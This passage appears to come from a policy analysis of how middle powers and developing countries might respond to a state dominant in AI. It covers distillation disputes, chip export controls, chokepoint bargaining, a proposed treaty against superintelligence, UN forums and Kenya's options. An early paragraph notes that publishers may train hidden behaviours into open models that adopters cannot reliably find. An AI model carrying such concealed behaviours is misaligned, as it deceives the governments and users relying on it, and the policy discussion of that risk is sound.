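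Even a country with a steady supply of open models has to trust their publishers. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but still a possible source of dependence. An adopter relies on the publisher for the next version and for the training of the current one. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned of censorship and weak security in DeepSeek's models. Local engineers can correct the faults they find, but they cannot reliably find every behaviour a publisher has trained into a model.

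### The disputes over distillation

Distillation is legal and common, though American developers' terms generally forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that in July he said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its new Kimi K3. CyberScoop notes that he did not explain how the government reached that conclusion.

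China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that Washington had no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Moonshot credits changes to K3's architecture.

Distilling Fable probably explains only part of K3's ability, given the dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and Fable was unavailable for 19 of the days in between. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in post-training, but it could hardly have pretrained such a large model in that time.

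K3 also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A distilled model learns from its teacher's outputs, and Fable's safeguards block many requests related to cyberattacks. A leader could therefore keep its models' most dangerous capabilities from followers while still selling ordinary access.

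Policing distillation is difficult. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NPR (2026) that finding it among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless introduced new safeguards in October, and that the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation by then. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release. Reuters' sources blame both the safeguards and new American limits on computing power, so nobody can yet separate the two effects.

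A Korean or Brazilian company that distilled a closed American model without permission could lose access to it. Distilling an open model would be safer, because the company would run that model on its own chips and nobody could switch it off. The dispute over distillation threatens third countries mainly by slowing the Chinese developers whose models they download.

### Chips and the cost of running large models

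The American chip rule of November 2026 affects follower countries both through the licences they need themselves and through its effect on Chinese developers. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some data centres abroad need American permission to keep serving Chinese developers after 17 February 2027, so those developers may lose computing power they rent. A Thai ministry could therefore need a licence for its own chips and wait longer for the next free Chinese model.

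Chinese developers differ in how exposed they are. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for determining whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

Models with free weights can also be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each took up one byte, as when CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Smaller or more efficient models cost far less. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A government that hosted its own copy would pay for the chips even when they were idle, so its cost per answer could be higher.

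Countries that wait need less hardware to run a model of a given capability. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

### Whether near-frontier AI is good enough

Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that countries such as Britain and Canada should focus on using AI widely, because a model nearly as good as the best is enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. Chatham House notes that Indonesia has more than 280 million people and a large digital economy, but gaps in skills and literacy limit how much AI it can use. A slightly better model would do little to close those gaps.

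Wide use of a weaker model can be worth more than limited use of a better one. Suppose one country uses a frontier model worth 100 per task for a tenth of suitable tasks, while another uses an older model worth 80 per task for four tenths of them. Averaged over all suitable tasks, the first country gains 10 per task and the second gains 32. The frontier model would have to be worth more than 320 per task to reverse the result. That is implausible for translating forms, but possible in fields where the newest model can do something the older one cannot do at all.

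*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) makes the opposing case that if the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, a country must own one or be at the mercy of those who do. Leicht has long doubted that the best systems give such an advantage, but he thinks the evidence for it is growing. Being first matters most where the winner takes everything, as when two laboratories race for the same patent. It would also matter if the leader's models sped up its AI research, because D would fall and followers with the same lag would be further behind.

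Even in security, protection does not always depend on having the newest model. Users who install updates quickly are less exposed to attacks like the ones GLM-5.3 built for Firefox, whatever AI they own. Near-frontier models are probably good enough for most civilian work in 2026, but they are much less likely to be good enough for fighting a war or refusing the demands of a state with far better AI.

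### If the dominant state stopped publishing and selling

A follower that lost access to new weights, outputs and chips would keep the models it had downloaded, the chips it had installed and the skills of its engineers. It could still adapt those models and distil them into smaller ones that need less hardware.

The follower's relative position would still worsen quickly. Suppose it was four months behind and the leader's capability doubled every four months. If the follower made no progress for two years, its disadvantage would grow from twofold to 128-fold. If its own researchers doubled its capability every year, the disadvantage would still reach 32-fold.

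Which models other countries could still follow would depend on which state was dominant. If the United States withheld its models and chips, Chinese developers would still have reason to publish their models, but they would probably fall further behind without American chips and model outputs. If China were dominant and stopped publishing, American developers might release more open models to win customers, as OpenAI did on a small scale in 2025. In both cases the runner-up would have more reason to share its models than the leader, so third countries could probably keep following the runner-up.

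## Coalitions of middle powers against a dominant state

Countries that want more security than fast following offers, but cannot afford a frontier model alone, could form a coalition to build a rival to the leader's models, bargain with the leader for access to them, or try to stop or control the leader's project. Building a rival would require money, engineers and chips. Bargaining would require members whose products the leader cannot quickly replace, and stopping the leader would require members with a large enough share of the world economy that isolating the leader would hurt it.

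### Building a rival model

*Capability club*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that the EU lead a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund joint research, and the EU would let the others use its AI gigafactories in return for money and access to their computing centres. Matching the United States or China by the same methods is probably too expensive for any one of these governments, so the club would also invest in other approaches, such as AI for robots. It would leave regulation for later, because India and Japan care more about innovation than rules.

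*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic about conventional models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote it with researchers from six European institutions, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025). They expect the members' combined computing power to be enough to train a frontier model within a few years, but say keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

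Supporters of such projects often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus. Twelve states founded CERN in 1954, and members pay roughly in proportion to national income, which settles how to divide the costs. But CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A model meant to protect its owners from a dominant state would have military uses, and the owners would have to keep its weights secret.

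Airbus is a closer comparison because it set out to compete with American companies. France and West Germany launched its first aircraft in 1969 with government money. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 34 years later, and an AI coalition could not wait that long. The first Airbus also flew on American engines, which Washington allowed General Electric to sell. A coalition's first model would almost certainly need American chips, and a dominant United States might refuse to supply them.

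### What $500 billion would buy

In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. The $500 billion works out to $125 billion a year, about half a per cent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the members he thinks most likely to join. He would set the project up like a private company, with great autonomy, and have governments pay for it as they pay for warplanes, without expecting a profit. He doubts any treasury would happily pay its share today.

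The largest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the coalition would spend less than a fifth as much each year. But most of those companies' chips serve customers, and a training project needs fewer, so Stargate is a better comparison. Its backers planned to invest up to $500 billion over four years when they announced it in January 2025, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump's Stargate venture fires starting gun on AI space odyssey*. Leicht's budget would therefore pay for roughly what one American venture planned to build, which is plausibly enough for one attempt to reach the frontier but not enough to stay there.

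Money would not secure the chips. Leicht guesses that the project needs about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so together they would have about two fifths of the computing power of the world stock that Stanford counted. If that stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the same chips would provide only about 4 per cent of it two years later. The EU's planned gigafactories would fall far short, since seven of them with 100,000 chips each would hold 700,000.

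The project would also need coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. The best ones are American. Leicht thinks that engineers who left an American laboratory for a European one without these tools would work much more slowly, and that the gap would widen as their former employers' tools improved. He proposes securing access to American agents at the start and using them to build a replacement as soon as possible. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Europe has no frontier laboratory for these engineers to join, and that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build.

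A coalition's effort to build a rival model is much more realistic as a response to Chinese dominance than to American dominance. If China were dominant, the United States would have reason to join the project instead of obstructing it, and the coalition would gain Nvidia's chips, American coding agents and several laboratories.

Forethought would rather have middle powers invest in factories, robots and semiconductors than in a rival model. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) likewise argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is good advice if the leader keeps selling access to its AI. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj worries that his $500 billion plan could become an excuse to do nothing. A smaller joint laboratory would not match the leader, but it could train engineers and keep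 a near-frontier model running, which would make losing access to the leader's AI less damaging.

### Bargaining with chokepoints

Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that self-sufficiency is an illusion and that middle powers gain more by combining the parts of the supply chain they already control. A chokepoint is a part of that chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly replace. The replacement times below are rough estimates based on how long similar projects have taken.

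| Holder | What the leader needs | Time for the United States to replace it | Why the threat may fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines | Perhaps 10 years | The machines contain American parts, and those already installed keep running |
| Taiwan | TSMC's most advanced chips | 5 to 10 years at full volume | Taiwan needs American protection from China |
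| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | 3 to 5 years | Chips bring in about a quarter of its export earnings |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals and coating machines | 1 to 5 years, depending on the product | Japan also needs American protection |

The first American research consortium on extreme ultraviolet light began in 1997, and engineers needed more than 20 years to reach mass production of chips with it, in 2019. Copying an existing machine should be quicker, especially with help from advanced AI. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production, but its output is only a small fraction of TSMC's output in Taiwan.

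South Korea's experience shows how a threat to cut off supplies can weaken once a country carries it out. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan restricted exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea. Liu notes that South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Korean companies soon replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but years later they still bought most of their advanced light-sensitive chemicals from Japan. A dominant AI state facing a coalition would also start developing its own suppliers at once, and would have far more money to spend on it than South Korea did.

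The chokepoints would also take effect at different speeds. Existing factories could keep making chips without new Dutch machines, so the leader might not face a shortage for a year or more. Halting supplies of memory or finished chips would hurt within months. But the coalition's own data centres and other customers would run short too, and a Chinese rival with its own factories would narrow the gap with an American leader. Some members would see that as a reason not to cut off supplies at all.

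The United States could retaliate well beyond AI. Leicht lists tariffs on unrelated goods, an end to intelligence sharing, and bans on Nvidia chips or coding agents. Washington could also withhold the American-made light sources in ASML's machines, or the American software that engineers everywhere use to design chips. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls using the semiconductor supply chain to halt AI development "economically suicidal". An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that a middle power can resist coercion only if conquering it would be slow and costly, and that economic indispensability helps only if that condition is met. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on American forces for much of their defence, so they would be poor members of a coalition against the United States.

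One proposal is for middle powers to trade computing capacity for access to AI models. They would build data centres quickly, rent the capacity to American companies and ask in return that every model sold in the United States also be sold in their own countries. They would sign agreements with the companies rather than the American government, so that Nvidia or Anthropic would lobby for them if the government restricted access. Such lobbying might shorten a cut-off like the one in June, but it could not prevent one.

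If China were dominant, the same countries would have American protection and much less to lose. But China already works without ASML's best machines, so they would need other chokepoints, such as silicon purification. Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon that China uses, according to Liu. China would respond by restricting its rare earth exports.

### An agreement to stop superintelligence

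Amadori and colleagues, who described the Vassal's Wager, propose that middle powers escape it by preventing anyone from building artificial superintelligence. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, they assume that a lead in automated AI research can only grow. Middle powers would therefore have no second chance and could not wait for either superpower to agree to stop.

Their agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20 per cent of world GDP and at least 20 per cent of world population. Until then members pay little and provoke nobody. Afterwards they apply the following measures:

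1. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly limits trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.
2. If a state pursues dangerous AI research outside the agreement's inspection system, they tighten the controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
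3. In extreme cases they treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement ties each penalty to a red line that members set beforehand, and all members impose the penalty together. The target can therefore foresee the penalty for crossing a line, and it cannot single out one country as the instigator. Amadori and colleagues expect membership to become more attractive as the bloc grows, until either superpower could badly hurt the other by joining. Both might then prefer an agreement to a race.

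The population part of the threshold would be harder to meet than the economic part. Rasmussen's *After the Rupture* proposes the D7, a democratic alliance of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Together they have around 30 per cent of world GDP but less than a tenth of the world's people. To meet the threshold, the group would need India, or several other large developing countries, whose governments may fear missing out on AI more than they fear superintelligence.

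The inspection system could come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The draft relies on American and Chinese leadership, but MIRI argues that it could still work with incomplete membership if the members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have the factories, but American companies own most of the chips and cloud computing.

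The claimed right of self-defence resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between great powers, which Delaney discusses in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Fear of such attacks is meant to keep states from racing. MIRI's *Summary* says its draft treaty would also allow narrow cyber and military operations if other methods failed. But most middle powers, unlike a superpower, could not survive the retaliation. Among the likely members, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and neither could expect the others to join an attack on American soil. The legal claim is also weak because the UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one.

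Amadori and colleagues concede that economic pressure might also fail against a government that expects to reach superintelligence in a few years, because that government might accept years of isolation in exchange for permanent victory. The agreement would therefore have to start early, when fewer leaders believe in the danger.

### How a leader could break a coalition

Leicht calls the plan an all-in strategy with no way out and great rewards for members that defect. He also worries about defection from his own building project. The United States could offer one close ally, such as Britain, huge investments in data centres and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that the ally would refuse.

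A coalition might succeed with small losses to its members, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Five countries threaten to withhold supplies until the dominant state accepts limits on its AI, and the threat can succeed only if at least four of them hold out. Success is worth 10 to each of the five, whether or not it took part, and each country that holds out loses 3 from reduced trade and retaliation.

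If all five hold out, each gains 7. But one country could free ride by dropping out and gain the full 10 if the other four succeed. The coalition then needs all four remaining members. Each of them gains 7 by staying and nothing by leaving, so the leader can break the coalition by paying one of them slightly more than 7. The five countries would then miss out on gains worth 38 in total. The leader may be able to pay much less, because a member that expects others to accept payment and leave would lose 3 by staying and would take almost any offer.

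Now each country pays a deposit of 6 at the start and loses it by leaving early. A free rider gets 10 minus 6, or 4, which is less than the 7 it would get by staying. A member that expects the coalition to collapse would lose 3 by staying and 6 by leaving, so it has no reason to leave in a panic. To break the coalition, the leader would have to buy two countries. If each believed that the rest would hold out, the first would want a little over 3 to leave and the second a little over 13. Any deposit above 3 would remove the incentive to free ride or panic, but if the leader could pay 16, or even 160, members could not afford a deposit large enough to stop it.

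Someone who helped write the agreement has given a similar reply to the objection that Washington would get members to defect one by one. He said the first version did not address this, but very heavy penalties for defecting might help. Penalties that members impose after a defection are less reliable than deposits, because the coalition may no longer exist by then. Leicht's remedy is closer to a deposit, because members of his coalition would commit most of their money, staff and computing power at the start.

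The second reply was that members would have to believe deeply in the danger. A government that expects superintelligence to end its country's independence, whoever builds it, has little reason to accept a bribe. That is true, but the plan then depends on persuading perhaps twenty governments and keeping them persuaded through several elections, while the leading state would need to find only one or two doubters.

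### Davos, New York and Paris

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, centred a widely shared speech in Davos in January 2026 on a call for middle powers to work together so that stronger countries could not coerce them one at a time. He said Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI to avoid a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers". He proposed no AI treaty or joint model, but two declarations later that year were more specific.

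| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the UAE; also the European Commission's president | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
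| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Notable absentees | United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Britain, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea; Google, Meta, all Chinese developers |

Norway and Finland led the first statement, which has 22 signatories and is published in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The statement includes no funding commitments or threats.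 Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as just a call to action, though perhaps a sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate.

The Paris list is shorter, with six governments, all but France having already signed the Call for Control. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society signatories. Signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a shared repository. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised ways to interrupt their models, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale cross-border harm. Libnanews' *International security of the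 AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or penalties.

Ten companies signed, but some press reports counted seven because only seven sent executives to the meeting. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary also took part, but their countries are not on the Canadian list of signatories. Both texts stayed open to further signatures, so these countries may still sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a leading subject of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's Sanae Takaichi supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but said that states could supervise models in different ways.

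Neither group could carry out the plan that Amadori and colleagues envisage. The 20 countries behind the Call for Control have about 15 per cent of world output and 6 per cent of world population, too little to meet either threshold. Of the four chokepoint holders, only the Netherlands signed either text. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also joined Washington's San Francisco Declaration on supply chains in November, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use those supply chains against the United States.

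The declarations are also weak evidence of soft balancing in Pape's sense. Both texts apply to frontier developers of any nationality, and two of the leading American developers signed the second. Governments worried about cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI would want these rules even if the best models came from a country whose power did not worry them. T. V. Paul's broader definition fits somewhat better, because an institution able to verify what happens inside data centres would limit a leading state, and governments that had already agreed on tests and incident reports could set one up faster.

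The signatories would have more influence if the leader in AI were American than if it were Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to cooperate with independent evaluators, and European governments could hold them to that promise by making evaluation a condition of public contracts. No Chinese developer has made that promise in either text.

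## Developing countries acting together

Most developing countries make no chips and have little money for joint projects, so they would add little to a coalition of middle powers. But their negotiating bloc at the United Nations, the Group of 77 (G77), has 134 members, enough for a two-thirds majority in the 193-member General Assembly. China usually joins the group's statements. The G77 has twice tried to use its majority to get money and technology from richer states, first over world trade in the 1970s and then over seabed mining.

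### What they can offer or withhold

A majority in the General Assembly can set up UN bodies, choose what they study, and make the dominant state's rules look more or less legitimate, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations, so they can't force a company to share a model. Agreement on technical standards has more practical effect. Governments without domestic AI developers often adopt international standards unchanged, so a standard that suits the G77 can open dozens of markets at once. If G77 members rejected the dominant state's standard and agreed on another, developers would have to meet both or lose sales.

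Developing countries other than China have about two thirds of the world's people, but so far they buy little AI. Some also have minerals that other countries already need. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines around 70 per cent of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and switched to quotas in October, and the price more than doubled. But AI chips need little cobalt, and Chinese companies refine most of the world's supply. Data centres and power grids need a lot of copper, but so many countries mine it that a joint cut in supply would be difficult.

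Data is valuable only if developers don't already have it. They have copied most public text, but they usually need permission or local help to get hospital records, crop surveys and recordings of less common languages.

### What the forums have produced

Between 2024 and 2026, developing countries won most of the UN bodies they wanted and very little money.

| Forum | Decision | Money | Delivered by late November 2026 |
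| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Assembly, March and July 2024 | An American resolution on safe AI for development and a Chinese one on building AI capacity, both by consensus | None | Agreed principles |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | A scientific panel, an annual dialogue and a study of funding | None | All three |
| UN scientific panel, August 2025 | Forty experts assess the evidence each year but prescribe no policy | Existing UN resources and donations | A preliminary report |
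| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, August 2025 | Up to two days of talks a year | Existing UN resources and donations | One meeting |
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | A continental plan for 2025 to 2030 | Left to members and partners | A framework for national strategies |
| BRICS leaders' statement, July 2025 | UN-led governance and fairer access to AI | None | A common position |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which founded the panel and the Dialogue, excludes military AI from both, so neither body can deal with the uses of AI most likely to give one state a decisive strategic advantage. The Assembly can reconsider both bodies when it reviews them in the session that starts in September 2027.

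The Assembly adopted that text without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to Daily Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. The majority still cannot make American companies open their models to the panel.

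Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Before the meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, had urged it to end with a few workstreams with named leaders and regular reporting. The four areas of convergence listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* include none of these. The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, will be harder because its chairs must seek agreement between governments on priorities. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

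The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposed a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion, which would start with countries that lack basic computing, data and skills. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion in February 2026 (Anews, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In November he still described the fund as a proposal (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026), though a UN-backed training network had grown to 27 centres.

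If the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million, roughly the price of 1,000 H100 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. One idea in the study is for technology companies to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. This would raise $100 million to $500 million on every $1 trillion of transactions, but no company would have to take part. The UN has no spare money. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, cite Guterres's warning in January that the UN risked "imminent financial collapse".

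At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI across the continent, about twice what the first phase of Stargate UAE will cost. According to the UN study, many aspects of such announcements are preliminary, and several include no clear source of money.

Outside donors are spending much smaller sums. The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion AI initiative for Africa in November 2025 and a year later was deploying just over a tenth of that amount, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The money goes through an export-finance office, so it also helps Emirati companies win African customers. South Korea and the Asian Development Bank set up a $20 million fund for Asia and the Pacific, according to WAM's *ADB, Republic of Korea establish $20 million fund to expand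 AI* (2026).

### Shared demands and separate interests

Developing countries broadly agree in demanding access to AI, computing power, training and a say in the rules. In its statement to the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres, including technology transfer. It also asked for financing, but only on a voluntary basis. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) considers access to technology the only theme of the meeting that could produce real commitments.

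The same analysis points out that the G77 statement never mentions human rights, although Uruguay, whose delegate read it out, stressed them in its own statement. The group's members also differ over money and alliances:

- **Energy.** The Gulf's oil and gas exporters can pay for chips and power plants, and they have made their own deals with Washington. Importers such as Kenya and Rwanda need grants or cheap loans, and some may borrow from the Gulf to buy Gulf technology.
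- **Data centres.** Malaysia and South Africa already host large data centres and want more chips and investment. A country with none, such as Chad, mainly needs cheap and dependable service from abroad. A joint rule that data must stay at home would bring business to the hosts and raise costs for Chad.
- **Alignment.** India, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates have joined Washington's Pax Silica, while Indonesia and Pakistan helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

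The BRICS countries are similarly divided. At their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, their leaders backed UN-led rules and called for fair payment for data and content used by AI. India took over the chair in 2026. That July, three members (Brazil, Indonesia and Russia) went further than the summit statement by joining China in founding its new organisation.

### The New International Economic Order

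Developing countries asked for much more in the 1970s. In May 1974 they persuaded the General Assembly to call for a New International Economic Order, with better commodity prices, easier access to technology and national control over foreign companies. In December the Assembly adopted a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it, and Japan, France, Italy and Canada abstained, so the countries that would have had to provide most of the money and technology had not agreed to do so.

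The oil exporters' cartel, OPEC, had just roughly quadrupled the price of oil within months. Few other minerals gave producers that much power over prices. Jamaica sharply raised its taxes on bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in 1974, and companies gradually moved production to countries such as Australia and Guinea. Expensive oil also hurt the many developing countries that imported it. OPEC members set up a fund to lend to them in 1976, but the loans covered only part of the extra cost. When a debt crisis began in 1982, many governments had to accept their lenders' conditions and could no longer demand better terms from the same countries.

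Negotiators spent years on an international code for technology transfer and never finished it. A fund to stabilise commodity prices shrank from a proposed $6 billion to $750 million.

Smaller groups did better when they had something to trade. In the Lomé Convention of 1975, the European Community gave 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries duty-free entry for most of their exports without asking for the same in return. It also promised compensation if their earnings from certain crops and minerals fell. The Europeans wanted secure supplies of raw materials and continued influence in their former colonies, so those countries could ask for better terms.

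### The deep seabed

The General Assembly declared the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" in 1970. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, adopted by 130 votes to 4, turned this principle into duties. A mining company had to propose two sites and leave one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, an international mining company. The company also had to offer the Enterprise its technology on commercial terms. Production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

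The United States voted against the convention, and most industrial countries stayed out. By the early 1990s the convention was about to take effect without the states that had the mining technology and most of the money. A 1994 agreement removed mandatory technology transfer, the production limits, and governments' obligation to fund the Enterprise's first mine. It kept the reserved sites and the principle of common heritage. Most industrial countries then joined.

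The developing countries' votes influenced the final terms but did not get them the promised technology. Industrial countries compromised because they needed general consent to secure legal rights for their mining companies and to settle rules on where ships, including warships, could sail. The United States never ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters, which bypass the treaty.

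### A leader that needs nobody's minerals or markets

An AI developer needs far less consent from other countries than a seabed miner does, because it can train a model in its own country without legal title from anyone else. No treaty on AI is tied to something its country's navy wants, either. While two states compete in AI, developing countries can still ask for chips, training or model weights in return for minerals, building sites and votes.

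If the dominant state found substitutes for scarce metals and grew rich without foreign customers, developing countries could no longer hurt it by limiting mineral exports or closing their markets. They could still embarrass it with UN votes, but a resolution would not help a country like Congo obtain chips.

Developing countries would keep some leverage over problems the leader could not solve alone. If criminals could run a stolen model anywhere, the leader might want every government to inspect data centres, arrest users and report attacks. The G77 could ask for better access to the leader's AI in return, since even a few uncooperative countries could give the criminals a refuge. But its members would suffer from the same crimes, so a threat not to cooperate would be only partly believable. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might also enforce the rules itself.

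The G77 would face different problems depending on whether the United States or China dominated AI. The United States has already rejected the UN bodies that the majority created, so it could ignore them without reversing its policy. China has promised developing countries an equal right to AI, so it would look worse than the United States if it refused them access. But China usually speaks alongside the G77, and members that had relied on it to strengthen their statements would have to direct their demands at China itself.

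### Kenya's options

Kenya has ties to both leading AI states, the United States and China. In 2024, the United States named it a major non-NATO ally, and Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre there. Huawei built the government's data centre at Konza, south of Nairobi, with Chinese finance. Kenya published a national AI strategy in 2025, in line with the African Union's plan. President William Ruto signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI and for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, according to the President of Finland.

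Kenya can bargain over the planned data centre because the companies need its land, permits and electricity. The companies envisaged a first phase of 100 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 H100 chips. If Kenya obtained 2 per cent of that capacity for its universities and ministries, they could use about 1,400 chips. Kenya would probably gain less from the UN fund, because most of the early money would probably go to the 92 vulnerable countries (the least developed, landlocked or small island states), and Kenya is not one of them.

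The reserved chips would belong to foreign companies, which could still revoke Kenya's access. Kenya should therefore also ask for model weights that it could run at Konza, and ask before construction, while it can still refuse them the site. It can offer only limited power, because at the full gigawatt the companies have discussed, the data centre would use about 40 per cent as much electricity as the whole country does at its peak.

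Kenya can also trade data, within limits set by its courts. In December 2025 it signed a five-year health agreement in which the United States promised up to $1.6 billion, but a Kenyan court soon suspended the parts on sharing health data. Privacy law can strengthen a government's bargaining position, because the government can credibly insist that foreign buyers accept safeguards.

Under American dominance, Kenya would probably keep using American cloud services on whatever terms it could get, with Konza and downloaded models as a modest backup. It would gain most from buying jointly with other African countries, since Washington could easily ignore Kenya alone. Under Chinese dominance, Kenya's Huawei equipment would make it easier to switch to Chinese AI, but Kenya also owes Chinese lenders billions of dollars, mostly for a railway. Beijing could offer easier repayment terms in return for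 Kenya choosing a particular AI supplier. In either case, Ruto's signature on the September call would not harm the dominant state, though it might help Kenya get independent tests of the models it had to use.

### Whether sharing the benefits would be enough

The dominant state might expect to satisfy most developing countries by giving them cheap models, training and cash. The G77 calls AI "first and foremost" a development issue, and many of its members are far from needing a frontier model of their own. The UN study reports that 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. A ministry without reliable electricity or trained staff would gain more from a free AI medical assistant than from a vote on how companies train AI.

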